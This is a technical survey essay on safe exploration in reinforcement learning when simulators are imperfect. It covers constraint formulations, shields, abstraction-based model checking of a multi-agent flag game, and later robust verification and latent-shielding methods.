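# Safe exploration with unfaithful simulators

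## Exploring safely with the help of a simulator

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers often move the risky part of the work into a simulator, which is anything they query in place of the real environment, such as a set of hand-written rules, a physics engine, or a model fitted to data. The agent can practise in the simulator, its designers can use it to prove that a policy is safe, or a program can use it to check each action before the agent takes it. All of these uses depend on the simulator matching the real environment where safety is at stake, and no simulator matches it everywhere.

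### Learning by trial, and what a trial can cost

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery drone on a map of square cells, some of which hold buildings. The drone's state is the cell it occupies, and its four possible actions in each state are north, east, south and west. Wind from the southwest makes the outcome uncertain, so a drone that heads north from cell 4A arrives in cell 4B with probability *p* and drifts into cell 5B, a building, with probability 1 − *p*. Each state and action has its own set of these transition probabilities. The reward includes a bonus for reaching the delivery point, a small deduction for every step and a penalty for a crash. A policy is the rule the agent, here the drone, uses to choose its action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a high total reward. States,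 actions, transition probabilities and reward together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The designers usually don't know every transition probability, so they can't calculate the best route in advance, and the agent has to estimate the probabilities from experience. Suppose it has delivered ten packages by flying the long way around the buildings. It has learned nothing from those flights about the quicker route through the narrow gap between the buildings. The wind there might push the drone into a wall on one pass in a hundred or one in three, and the agent can find out only by flying through.

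Common exploration rules ignore this danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some of the time, and R-max treats any poorly known action as if it gave the highest possible reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that neither rule tries to avoid catastrophe. It adds that an explorer that follows one plan for a long time could do more harm than one that acts at random, because a coherent bad plan can lead it further into trouble. Bad exploration lowers the score in an Atari game, but it can crash a real helicopter.

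Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the difficulty of exploring safely to an assumption behind most exploration algorithms of the time. The proofs that these algorithms explore efficiently assumed that the environment is ergodic, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Informally, the agent can eventually undo every mistake. Most physical systems lack this property and, in the paper's words, "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place". A crashed helicopter, for example, is in an irreversible state because nothing it can do will put it back in the air.

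Moldovan and Abbeel defined a policy as safe at level δ if, when the experimenters call the agent back, some return policy brings it to its starting state with probability at least δ. Before setting out, the agent has to judge whether it will be able to return, so it needs some prior belief about places it has never visited. They proved that deciding whether a policy that is safe in this sense exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large problems. They therefore enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that also forbids some safe policies.

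Engineers can more simply write the precautions by hand. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learning agent and make the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all in advance, but they doubt that anyone could list all the ways an agent running a power grid could fail.

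### What counts as safe

A method that promises safety needs a statement of what it promises. A violation is an entry into a state, or an incurred cost, that the safety requirement forbids, and a safety constraint is a stated limit on violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing one. Two matter most for what follows. The first limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state within *H* steps, where *H* is the horizon:

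$$\Pr\big[\,s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H\,\big] \le \delta$$

The other attaches a cost *c* to each state and action and limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} c(s_h, a_h)\Big] \le d$$

A limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of a violation can rule out different policies. Suppose the drone incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in forbidden airspace. Policy A enters it on one flight in a hundred and stays for fifty steps. Policy B enters it on every second flight, for a single step. Both have an expected cost of 0.5 per flight, but the probability of a violation is 1% for A and 50% for B. Any limit on expected cost therefore accepts both policies or rejects both, while a 5% limit on probability accepts A and rejects B.

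The probability of a violation never exceeds the expected number of violating steps, because any flight with a violation contains at least one such step. Engineers who find the probability hard to optimise directly can therefore limit the expected number to 0.05, which guarantees that the probability is at most 5%. This stricter limit rules out policy A, even though policy A meets the original requirement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend a training method from cost limits to probability limits in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they likewise note that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint but that the two are not equivalent.

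Neither form guarantees that an individual run will be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its limit applies to the average over many runs and that a single run may exceed it.

A constraint also has to apply to some period. Safety after learning concerns only the final policy, so an agent that crashes two hundred drones while learning to fly safely satisfies it. Safety during learning is stricter because every policy the agent runs in the real environment must meet the limit, including the early ones. Mestres and colleagues note that several of the best-known constrained methods generally don't guarantee this. If the first policy is safe, their method keeps any excess over the limit small through a given number of policy updates, with a probability that falls linearly with that number. For example, if the bound has a one in 100,000 chance of failing at each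 update, it holds through a thousand updates with a probability of at least 99%.

Mestres and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and ran them without further learning on a humanoid robot and a small drone. The bound applies to the simulated robots, which don't need protection, so the safety of the real ones depends on how well the simulator matches them. The researchers also acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

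### Three uses of a simulator

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed "simulated exploration" among its research directions. An agent that does more of its exploring in simulation has fewer chances to cause a catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues cautioned that it "will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They left open how to update a policy safely from simulated runs that misrepresent the policy's consequences.

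Simulators are most often used for training. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time and without damage to hardware when a robot falls. The trained policy must then behave in the real environment much as it did in the simulator. The difference in behavior is the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap, and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. Both the size and the direction of the gap matter for safety, because a simulator that exaggerates danger makes the policy too cautious, while one that understates it can lead to crashes.

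Unlike ordinary testing, training also tends to exploit a simulator's errors, because the learning algorithm keeps whatever scores well. If an error in the physics rewards an impossible manoeuvre, training will tend to find it. The errors that affect the final policy are therefore a biased sample, weighted towards those that raise its score, and a simulator that is accurate on average may still give a badly wrong prediction of how that policy will perform.

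Engineers can also use a simulator to verify a policy before the agent runs it. The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states. Let *x*(*s*, *h*) be the probability of a crash within *h* steps from state *s*. In a building cell it is 1. In any other cell it is the average of *x*(*s*′, *h* − 1) over the possible next cells *s*′, weighted by the transition probabilities of the policy's action. A drone that heads north from cell 4A with *p* = 0.95 thus has a crash probability of at least 5%. If the real wind makes *p* equal to 0.90, the crash probability is at least 10%, so a policy that met an 8% limit in the simulator would exceed it in the real world. Verification requires reliable transition probabilities in every state that the policy can reach within the horizon, including rarely visited ones, and a model that marks every real hazard as unsafe. The result applies only to the policy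 that the engineers checked, so if the policy changes as the agent learns, they must repeat the calculation unless they verified a whole family of policies from the start.

The remaining use of a simulator is to consult it while the agent acts. A shield checks each proposed action against a model and blocks or replaces it if the predicted danger is too high. Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that overwrite unsafe actions and shields that give the agent a list of safe ones to choose from. With a probabilistic model, an action counts as unsafe if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps exceeds a threshold, even if the agent then acts as cautiously as possible. In one of their demonstrations, a learning drone shared a grid with a second drone, which was modeled as trying to collide with it. The unshielded learner collided repeatedly before it learned to avoid the other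 drone. The shielded learner never collided and needed a fraction of the time. The shield's model covered everything that could happen in that grid, but a model of a real site would not. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

A shield has an advantage over verification in advance because it starts each prediction from the agent's actual state, so errors in earlier predictions do not carry over into later ones. But the model must be right about every state a partly trained agent reaches and every action it proposes there, and the calculation has to finish before the agent moves. The shield also has to know the current state, and Koenighofer and colleagues observe that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

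### What "faithful" means

Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary. A simulator is faithful if it gives the same answer as the real environment to a particular safety question, for the policies the agent will run and the states those policies reach, even if its risk estimates are inexact. Suppose the question is whether the risk is below a 5% limit. A simulator that estimates the risk at 3% when the true risk is 2% is faithful on that question, because both values are below the limit. An error of the same size makes the simulator unfaithful if it estimates 4.5% when the true risk is 5.5%.

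Consider two simulators of the delivery drone. The crude one is the grid, which models neither rotors nor battery and uses a drift probability for each cell that engineers measured on slow real flights. The detailed one is a physics engine that computes the forces on every rotor blade but keeps the battery at full voltage throughout. The grid correctly predicts whether a certain slow route carries less than a 5% risk of touching a building. The physics engine predicts that the drone can still climb over a roof at the end of a long delivery, but the real drone fails to do so because its battery has run down. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely model batteries, because the voltage depends on load, temperature and age in complicated ways. The grid has no heights, so it cannot predict whether the drone will clear the roof. Its estimate of the risk of touching a building can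 also be wrong at full speed, because the wind displaces the drone differently and the measured drifts no longer apply.

A similar result was found on a real robot, although the measure was success at a task. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) describes training policies to steer the four-legged robot Spot to a goal. One kind of simulation moved the robot directly to the commanded position, while the other computed its legs, contacts and joint torques 240 times a second. In five test runs in an office lobby, the policy from the crude simulation reached the goal every time, while success rates for the detailed simulation were between 20% and 60%. Part of the difference comes from speed, since the crude simulation gave its policies ten times as much experience in less than half the time. Truong and colleagues also attribute it to overfitting to errors in the detailed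 physics. The crude simulation could leave out the legs because Spot's built-in controller controls them. Five runs are few, and the experimenters left the robot's collision avoidance on, so the trial is weak evidence about safety.

Engineers outside machine learning have long judged models by how well they suit their purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation "from the perspective of the intended uses" and gives each model a domain of validation, the region of inputs where its results compare well with reference data. The standard notes that a model will still produce results for inputs outside this region. Exploration pushes an agent towards such inputs, because it favours states with little data.

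Averaging over possible environments can make an unsafe policy look safe. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed two equally likely environments in which a policy is unsafe, although it looks safe in their average. To see how this can happen, suppose a door either always opens or never does, with even odds. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all pushes, so an agent that keeps pushing always gets out. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being locked in. Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the danger may lie in how often the agent repeats it. Knowing the states where the simulator is accurate is therefore not enough to determine whether a policy is safe.

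The set of policies also affects how much a model can simplify the environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) calls two models equivalent, for given policies and given functions of the state, if both yield the same one-step calculation of expected future value. A much simpler model can be exactly equivalent to the real environment in this sense. Adding policies to the set can only shrink the collection of equivalent models, until only a perfect model is left. For example, suppose an environment has ten states and four actions, and the model must be right about every function of the state. The paper's bound then leaves at most 300 free dimensions for an equivalent model when the set holds one policy, 200 for two independent policies, 100 for three and none for four.

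Their theorem concerns predictions of reward, but it should carry over to safety, because the probability of a violation is the expected total of a cost that equals 1 on the first violation and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps learning keeps adding policies, so a simulator that was good enough at first may not be good enough later, even if neither the simulator nor the world has changed. Designers with only a coarse simulator have reason to restrict what the agent may try.

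## Verifying a policy in an abstract model before training begins

Engineers can restrict what agents may try by fixing the outline of their behavior in advance, in a model small enough to check completely. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this for teams of agents, with a method called assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. The engineers first build an abstract model, in which one state stands for many detailed states of the environment. In that model they generate policies for the whole team, calculate the risk of each and pick one that meets the safety constraints. The agents start to learn only after this. A shield keeps them to the chosen policy, and they learn the details that the policy leaves open. George Mason and colleagues published an earlier single-agent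 method in 2018, but it required engineers to write the abstract model by hand and gave no proof that its results carried over to the detailed environment.

### The flag game and its constraints

El Mqirmi and colleagues tried the method on guarded flag collection, a computer game they took from Mason's team and extended to three agents. The agents should collect as many as they can of the six flags in a building of halls and rooms, then reach a goal area. Cameras watch four of the doorways, and an agent's run ends when a camera detects it. The probability of detection depends on how the agent crosses. At the doorway between Hall B and Room C, it is 0.15 in direct view, 0.10 in partial view and 0.05 in a hidden crossing. Between Room C and Room E, the figures are 0.21, 0.14 and 0.07.

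The game has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three, because the numbers of possible positions for each agent multiply together. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore wanted a smaller model for the safety calculation.

That calculation is called model checking. A program takes a model and a formally stated property and works out whether the property holds, or with what probability. To state the properties, El Mqirmi and colleagues used probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994. Its raw material is labels, statements that are true or false in each state, such as *captured₂* for "a camera has caught agent 2". "And" and "not" combine labels into larger statements. Other operators describe how a run unfolds. "Next *a*" means that *a* holds one step later. "*a* until *b*" means that *b* eventually holds and that *a* holds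 at every step before then, and a bounded version adds that *b* must arrive within *n* steps. Finally, the operator *P* attaches a limit on probability. The safety constraint for agent 2 reads

$$P_{<0.3}\,(\Diamond\, \mathit{captured}_2)$$

The diamond means "eventually" and is short for "true until *captured₂*". The formula holds if the probability that a camera ever catches agent 2 is below 0.3.

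Agent 3 has the same limit, and agent 1 has a stricter one of 0.15, as engineers might want for a more valuable robot. Another constraint keeps the probability that cameras catch all three agents below 0.15, but it is redundant because catching all three includes catching agent 1. No constraint limits the probability that cameras catch at least one agent. For performance, all three agents must reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, agent 1 must reach it with probability at least 0.85, and the expected team reward must be at least 7, counting one point for each flag and for each agent that arrives.

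The abstract model preserves only a weak fragment of PCTL, which lacks "next" and the bounded "until" and so cannot express a limit on the number of steps. This is not a problem for limiting the probability of capture, because an upper bound on the probability of capture at any time also applies to capture within *H* steps. But the fragment cannot express a requirement that a robot reach its charger within fifty steps.

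### Merging states without changing the answer

The abstract model uses options, which are actions that last several steps, such as "walk to Room C". Each option has a set of states where it can begin, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. The team picks its next joint option, one for each agent, when all the current options have ended.

An abstract model is useful for safety only if merging states leaves the capture probabilities unchanged. El Mqirmi and colleagues adapted an existing criterion for this, stutter bisimulation, to games with several agents. A stutter bisimulation is a way of grouping the states of two models into shared blocks. All states in a block must have the same labels. In addition, for any joint action *a* in a state *s₁* of the first model, each state *s₂* of the second model in the same block must offer a joint option *o* that leads to every block *C* with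 the same probability:

$$\sum_{s' \in C} P_1(s_1, a, s') \;=\; \sum_{s' \in C} P_2(s_2, o, s')$$

The same must hold with the two models swapped. The branching condition also requires the run to stay in its starting block until it enters the destination block.

A "stutter" step is one that changes no label. Suppose Hall B is a large room divided into cells. An agent beside the doorway can cross into Room C with a 0.15 probability of detection. An agent at the far end can walk to the doorway and then cross with the same probability of detection. The walk changes no label, so the two cells can share a block, and the abstract model can represent the whole hall as a single place. If part of the hall lies behind a one-way turnstile that leads away from the doorway, an agent there has no option that matches the crossing, so those cells need their own block.

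The method finds the blocks by partition refinement. It begins with one block for each combination of labels. It then looks for a transition that some states in a block can match and others cannot, and splits the block into those two groups. It repeats this until no such transitions remain, and the blocks then form a stutter bisimulation.

El Mqirmi and colleagues proved that if two games are stutter-bisimilar, any formula of the weak fragment that holds in one also holds in the other. They showed that each policy in one game has a counterpart in the other that produces matching sequences of blocks with equal probability, then used induction on the structure of the formula. An abstract model that is stutter-bisimilar to the game it abstracts is therefore faithful for every policy and every constraint the fragment can express.

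The theorem applies only if the probabilities match exactly. If one camera's rate is slightly off, the theorem gives no estimate of how far the capture probability might have moved. The abstract model also uses weights to combine the detailed states of a block, which cause no error if the states match. But if a camera detects agents on one side of a hall with probability 0.18 and on the other with probability 0.06, and agents cannot change sides, an equally weighted figure of 0.12 is wrong for both sides.

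The refinement procedure takes the whole detailed game as input, including its transition probabilities. The environment is therefore unknown only to the agents, and whoever builds the model needs to know the rules. El Mqirmi and colleagues, who describe the environment as unknown, add that for the flag game it is enough to know the layout of the rooms and each camera's lowest and highest detection probabilities, and that only the labels require expert knowledge.

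### Choosing a policy and training within it

The range of detection rates at each doorway gives two abstract models with the same states and options. The "safe" model uses the direct-view rates, which are the highest, and is used to check the safety constraints. The "optimal" model uses the hidden rates, which are the lowest, and is used to check performance.

The model checker was Storm, a program for probabilistic systems. Once a joint policy fixes the team's choice in every abstract state, the outcome depends only on chance, and the capture probability from each state can be computed with the same weighted averaging that gave the drone's crash probability. Without a horizon, the averages form a set of linear equations. An agent that crosses from Hall B into Room C and on into Room E, in direct view both times, has a capture probability of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.21, or about 0.33. If both crossings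 are hidden, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.12. Storm solves such equations for the whole model, so its answer has no sampling error, but the answer can still be wrong for the game if the rates are wrong.

El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint policies and checked each one, but only one met all the constraints. They had planned to choose from a set of policies that were good compromises between safety and reward. In the safe model, the probability that cameras catch agent 2 under the remaining policy is 0.297, just below the limit of 0.3. The probability is 0.176 for agent 3 and zero for agent 1. Because agent 2 is so close to the limit, there is little room for error in the rates, and a later section calculates how much.

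The agents then train in the detailed game. The abstract policy might send an agent from Hall B to Room C without specifying its path or whether it crosses hidden or in direct view, so the agent has to learn these details. El Mqirmi and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Each agent had its own network, learned independently and explored using the epsilon-greedy rule.

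The shield blocks any action that would lead to a state the abstract policy doesn't allow. The agent then stays where it is and receives a reward of −1. The shield also gives a reward of 1 for each completed option. It doesn't substitute a safe action, unlike some of the shields that Koenighofer and colleagues describe.

The branching condition was too strict for this purpose. Suppose the joint option sends agent 1 into Room A and agent 2 into Room B. Under the strict condition, both must step through their doorways at the same moment, because otherwise the team passes through a block that is neither the start nor the destination. A shield that made agents wait for one another would complicate learning and lead to worse policies. The relaxed condition lets different agents' labels change at different times, as long as each agent's labels go directly from their starting values to their final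 ones. The same rule applies separately to labels that describe the whole team, such as which flags are gone.

A second theorem shows that, under the relaxation, formulas about a single agent still carry over, and formulas that involve several agents carry over if they use only "eventually". The theorem therefore does not cover a requirement that agent 2 stay out of Room E until agent 1 has left it.

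Even the part about "eventually" needs care when the danger comes from a combination of positions. Suppose two robots must never be in Room A together, and the abstract policy has them swap places, one entering as the other leaves. In the abstract model the swap happens in one move, so the robots never meet. Under the relaxed condition, the first may enter before the second has left. Each robot's own labels have changed correctly, but both robots are in the room at once. Engineers can prevent this by giving "both in Room A" its own label. This counts as a label of the whole team, so the relaxed condition forbids the intermediate state. The constraints in the flag game don't have this problem because capture and arrival are permanent. If cameras have caught all three agents during an option, that is still true when the option ends.

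### Results in the flag game

El Mqirmi and colleagues trained the agents for 20,000 episodes in each of five independent runs, then tested each set of learned policies 10,000 times. They also measured agents that acted at random, with and without the shield. The capture probabilities were as follows.

| | Limit | Storm, safe model | Test after training with shield | Test after training without shield | Random actions, shield on | Random actions, no shield |
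|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.485 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.460 |
| Agent 3 | 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.519 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.115 |

The trained agents did much better than Storm's figures for the safe model because they learned to cross in hidden view. Agent 2's 0.118 is close to the value for crossing both a 0.05 doorway and the 0.07 doorway in hidden view, and agent 3's 0.052 is close to the value for crossing a single 0.05 doorway that way.

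The random agents are the best evidence for the shield, since early exploration is mostly random. Without the shield, cameras caught each agent in about half of all runs, far above the limits. With it, every agent stayed within its limit, but that still allows many captures. At a rate of 0.104, agent 2 would be caught about 2,000 times in 20,000 training episodes. That may be acceptable in a game, but few owners of a real robot would accept it, so the limit would need to be much lower.

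El Mqirmi and colleagues also report that agents trained without the shield reached an "unsafe" state in 61% of training episodes. In that comparison, a state counts as unsafe if it departs from the chosen abstract policy, and reaching one ends the episode. The 61% is therefore the share of episodes in which agents left the verified plan, not the share in which they were captured. Some of those departures may have been harmless, such as entering the wrong room through an unguarded doorway. After training, the two groups had nearly the same capture rates, and the team trained with the shield collected slightly more reward, 7.70 against 7.55.

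Another comparison used ordinary deep Q-learning with no abstract policy. Those agents also met the capture limits in the test, but mainly because they didn't try to collect all the flags. Agent 2 never reached the goal, and the team's reward was 5.33. The method also checks performance because a policy can meet a capture limit by doing very little.

The shield was off during the tests. El Mqirmi and colleagues argue that the agents no longer need it, because the penalties have taught them which actions are unsafe. But training with penalties doesn't prove that a network will choose correctly in every state, so the formal guarantee covers only the training period, and the evidence for the finished policies comes from testing. Storm calculated a 94.2% probability that agent 3 would reach the goal in the optimal model, but the trained agent reached it in 87.4% of the tests. In about 7% of the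 tests, it neither reached the goal nor was caught. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that cameras caught teammates too rarely in training for the remaining agents to learn what to do afterward.

### What must be true of the game

The guarantee during training depends on several conditions, all of which the flag game satisfies by design.

- The engineers know the transition probabilities, or at least correct upper bounds on the dangerous ones. A camera that is better than its specification breaks this condition.
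- The labels are correct and complete. Refinement starts from the labels, so if nobody has labeled a wet staircase as a hazard, the formulas cannot mention it and Storm cannot calculate the risk of a fall.
- The shield can forecast where each proposed action leads. A program can look this up in a game with known rules. On a real floor a robot may slip past the point where it meant to stop, and the forecast also depends on what the other agents do at the same moment.
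- Standing still is safe, because that is what a blocked agent does. In the flag game an agent runs a risk only when it crosses a guarded doorway. A drone that hovers uses up its battery, and a car that stops on a motorway is in danger.
- The rules stay the same from the check until the end of training. If a guard moves a camera halfway through, the abstract policy may lead agents straight past it.

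The theorem's first condition requires equal probabilities, but the safe model uses upper bounds. In the detailed game, an agent can cross from Hall B to Room C with a detection probability of 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, and a bisimilar model needs a matching option for each. The safe model, as El Mqirmi and colleagues describe it, has only the 0.15 option, so it isn't strictly bisimilar, and the theorem alone doesn't show that Storm's result holds in the game. Showing that also requires an argument, which the paper doesn't spell out, that higher detection rates can only raise the capture probability.

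For one agent on a fixed route, the argument works. Let *q* be the detection rate at the next doorway and *y* the probability of capture later on, if the agent gets through. The total capture probability is

$$x = q + (1-q)\,y$$

Since *y* is at most 1, *x* never falls when *q* rises, and it never falls when *y* rises either. Applying this from the last doorway back to the first shows that a model with the highest rates gives a capture probability at least as high as the real one, whichever way the agent crosses. This bound also covers cameras that are weaker than their stated rates, but not a camera whose direct-view rate is above the stated value. The range from 0.05 to 0.15 reflects the different ways the agent might learn to cross, not error in measuring the camera. An agent that crosses in direct view, as a beginner often will, leaves no margin for such error.

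With several agents the argument can fail, because what happens to one agent may change what another does. Suppose the policy sends agent 2 on from Room C to Room E only if agent 3 has got through a different guarded doorway, where the capture rate is also 0.15. In the safe model, agent 2's capture probability is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.21, or about 0.30. If the camera watching agent 3 is broken in the game, agent 3 always gets through, so agent 2 goes on more often and its capture probability rises to about 0.33. The pessimistic assumption about agent 3 therefore makes agent 2 look safer than it is, and the policy would pass a check against a limit of 0.31 in the safe model even though it exceeds that limit in the game.

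This may have happened in the experiment. The test figure for agent 2 suggests that its route goes through a 0.05 doorway and the 0.07 doorway. If it went through both in every run of the safe model, Storm should have returned about 0.33, and the policy would have failed. Storm returned 0.297, so in the safe model agent 2 presumably goes through one of the doorways less often, perhaps because the policy changes course when a camera catches agent 3. El Mqirmi and colleagues don't describe the route, so this is a guess. Engineers could find out by checking the chosen policy again with the rates for the other agents set low.

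Whether a constraint sets an upper or a lower limit also matters. El Mqirmi and colleagues checked the constraints on reaching the goal in the optimal model, so the results describe the best case. In the safe model, agent 2 reaches the goal with probability at most 0.703, below the required 0.8. Checking the best case is acceptable when reaching the goal only adds to a score. If the goal were a charging station that the robot needed to reach, the requirement would be a matter of safety, and engineers would have to check it with the highest detection rates. The safe model therefore covers upper limits on the probability that a single agent ever suffers permanent harm, provided that the agent's route doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

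A mismatch between model and game could not have affected the reported capture rates, because El Mqirmi and colleagues built the abstract model from the same game in which they trained and tested the agents, with the same cameras, layout and rates. The experiment is good evidence that the shield keeps agents to a verified plan when the model is right. It did not test a wrong model, so it cannot show how quickly the capture rate would rise with an error in a camera rate, or whether anyone would notice.

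### Verification since 2021

Later researchers have removed some of these conditions, and one line of work checks the trained networks themselves instead of an abstract model. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) treats the team as a single agent that takes joint actions. Starting from the initial state, the program computes each network's action, adds only the states that this joint action can lead to, and repeats. Storm then checks the resulting model. This method needs no bisimulation, and it closes the gap left by switching the shield off because it checks the policies the agents will run. However, the check comes after training, so it can't prevent harm while the agents learn. The engineers also still have to specify the environment, in this case in PRISM, a modeling language for probabilistic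 systems.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended the approach to games in which agents take turns. In one game, three agents collected coins on a four-by-four grid, and a collision ended the game. The check put the probability of a collision under the trained policies at 0.36, which the agents' average rewards would not have revealed. For the last phase of a simplified Pokémon battle, the model of everything that could happen had 31.5 million states and exhausted the computer's memory. The part that the trained policies could reach had only 6,720 states, and checking it took under seven minutes. The check of a complete battle had not finished after 24 hours. These runs used a laptop-class computer with 16 GB of main memory, so better hardware would raise the limits, but the flag game's 820 million states are far beyond them. The time and memory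 the method needs, however, depend on how many of those states a trained team would reach.

The requirement for exact probabilities has also weakened. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls it unrealistic in many settings and replaces each probability with an interval. It adds an imaginary opponent, nature, which picks the values inside the intervals that are worst for the property under test. The intervals are independent, so nature can choose a high value in one place and a low value in another. In the example of agents 2 and 3, this method would reveal the danger that does not appear in the safe model, because it would consider the worst case for agent 2, which combines high rates at its own doorways with a low rate at agent 3's. He and Parker built the method into the model checker PRISM-games. When two sides have opposite aims, such as a drone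 and the aircraft that might obstruct it, the method ran about as fast as verification with exact probabilities.

The intervals cover errors in the size of a probability, but not events that the engineers left out. He and Parker require each interval either to have a lower bound above zero or to be zero throughout, so that every version of the model contains the same possible transitions. This keeps the calculation tractable. A camera with a rate between 0.05 and 0.20 meets this requirement, but a camera that nobody knows about has a probability of zero in every version, so the worst case doesn't include it. Their method also takes the intervals as given, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the measurements used to set them.

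Shields have changed in a similar way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields for sets of transition probabilities estimated from samples. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses only information about which transitions are possible, though it still assumes an exact abstraction of the kind that bisimulation provides.

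## Checking each action against a simulator as the agent learns

For most environments, nobody can supply an exact abstract model. Researchers have therefore tried other models in shields, first the program that runs a simulated environment and then world models that the agent learns from its own experience. These were easier to obtain, but each change weakened the shield's guarantees.

With every model, the shield predicts what could follow from each action the agent proposes and replaces the action if the prediction violates the safety constraint.

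### A model written by hand

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2018. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) explains that the method needs a safety rule written in a formal logic and an abstract model that contains everything relevant to the rule. Before the agent starts to learn, a program solves the model as a game against an environment that always picks the worst possible outcome.

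*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a robot on a floor of square cells, where a conveyor belt carries anything on it into a vat of acid. To build a shield for this floor, a program would first mark the vat as unsafe, then the last cell of the belt, because no action there keeps the robot out of the vat. It would work back along the belt until it found no more cells to mark. While the robot learns, the shield blocks only the actions that could take it onto a marked cell.

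This calculation has no horizon, so it finds the danger however long the belt is. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate the shield's two guarantees in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes): an agent that starts in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Both guarantees hold only in the model, and He and colleagues say that writing such models is one of the most time-consuming and error-prone parts of shielding. The method also blocks any action that could lead to harm, however small the probability. Near a building in gusty wind, it might leave a drone with almost no allowed actions.

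### The program behind the simulation

Many agents learn in computer games, whose programs already contain the exact rules. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk used these programs to build a shield for Atari games, called bounded prescience shielding. Before each move, the shield runs the game's program forward for *H* steps to check whether the proposed action leads to a violation. This adds computation at every step, but nobody has to write an abstract model.

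The shield's look-ahead is also no longer unlimited. In He and colleagues' definition, an action passes if at least one *H*-step continuation contains no violation. If the belt takes eight steps to reach the vat, a shield that looks five steps ahead lets the robot step onto the belt. By the time the acid is within five steps, every continuation ends in it.

Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation required. With four actions there are 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences, and with Atari's 18 joystick commands there are almost 1.9 million. Goodall and Belardinelli report that Giacobbe's team used a look-ahead of five. This reduced violations of several "shallow" rules, meaning rules that are broken soon after the mistake.

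The program is an exact model only because the agent's whole world is the game. For a real robot, the engineers would have to use a physics engine instead, and the shield would inherit any errors in it.

### A model that the agent learns

He and colleagues wanted a shield for environments where engineers have neither an abstract model nor the program. They started from Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The world model compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. The prediction is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ.

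He and colleagues added a classifier that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. It learns from a signal that shows, after each step in the real environment, whether a violation occurred. Engineers therefore don't have to describe how the environment behaves, but they still need a reliable way to recognise a violation.

Their method, latent shielding, checks a proposed action as follows.

1. The shield runs the world model forward *N* times from the current latent state, for *H* steps each time. Each run starts with the proposed action and continues with the actions that the agent's own policy would choose, plus some random noise.
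2. The classifier labels every state in each run. A run counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.
3. The shield overrides the action if the share of unsafe runs exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\frac{\text{number of unsafe runs}}{N} > \varepsilon$$

4. To replace the action, the shield tries the other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent acts at random.

Because the runs follow the agent's own policy, latent shielding spends no computing time on futures the agent is unlikely to choose. But it therefore checks whether this agent would probably take a safe way out, whereas bounded prescience shielding checks only whether one exists. So latent shielding may stop a clumsy agent from crossing a ledge that a careful agent could cross.

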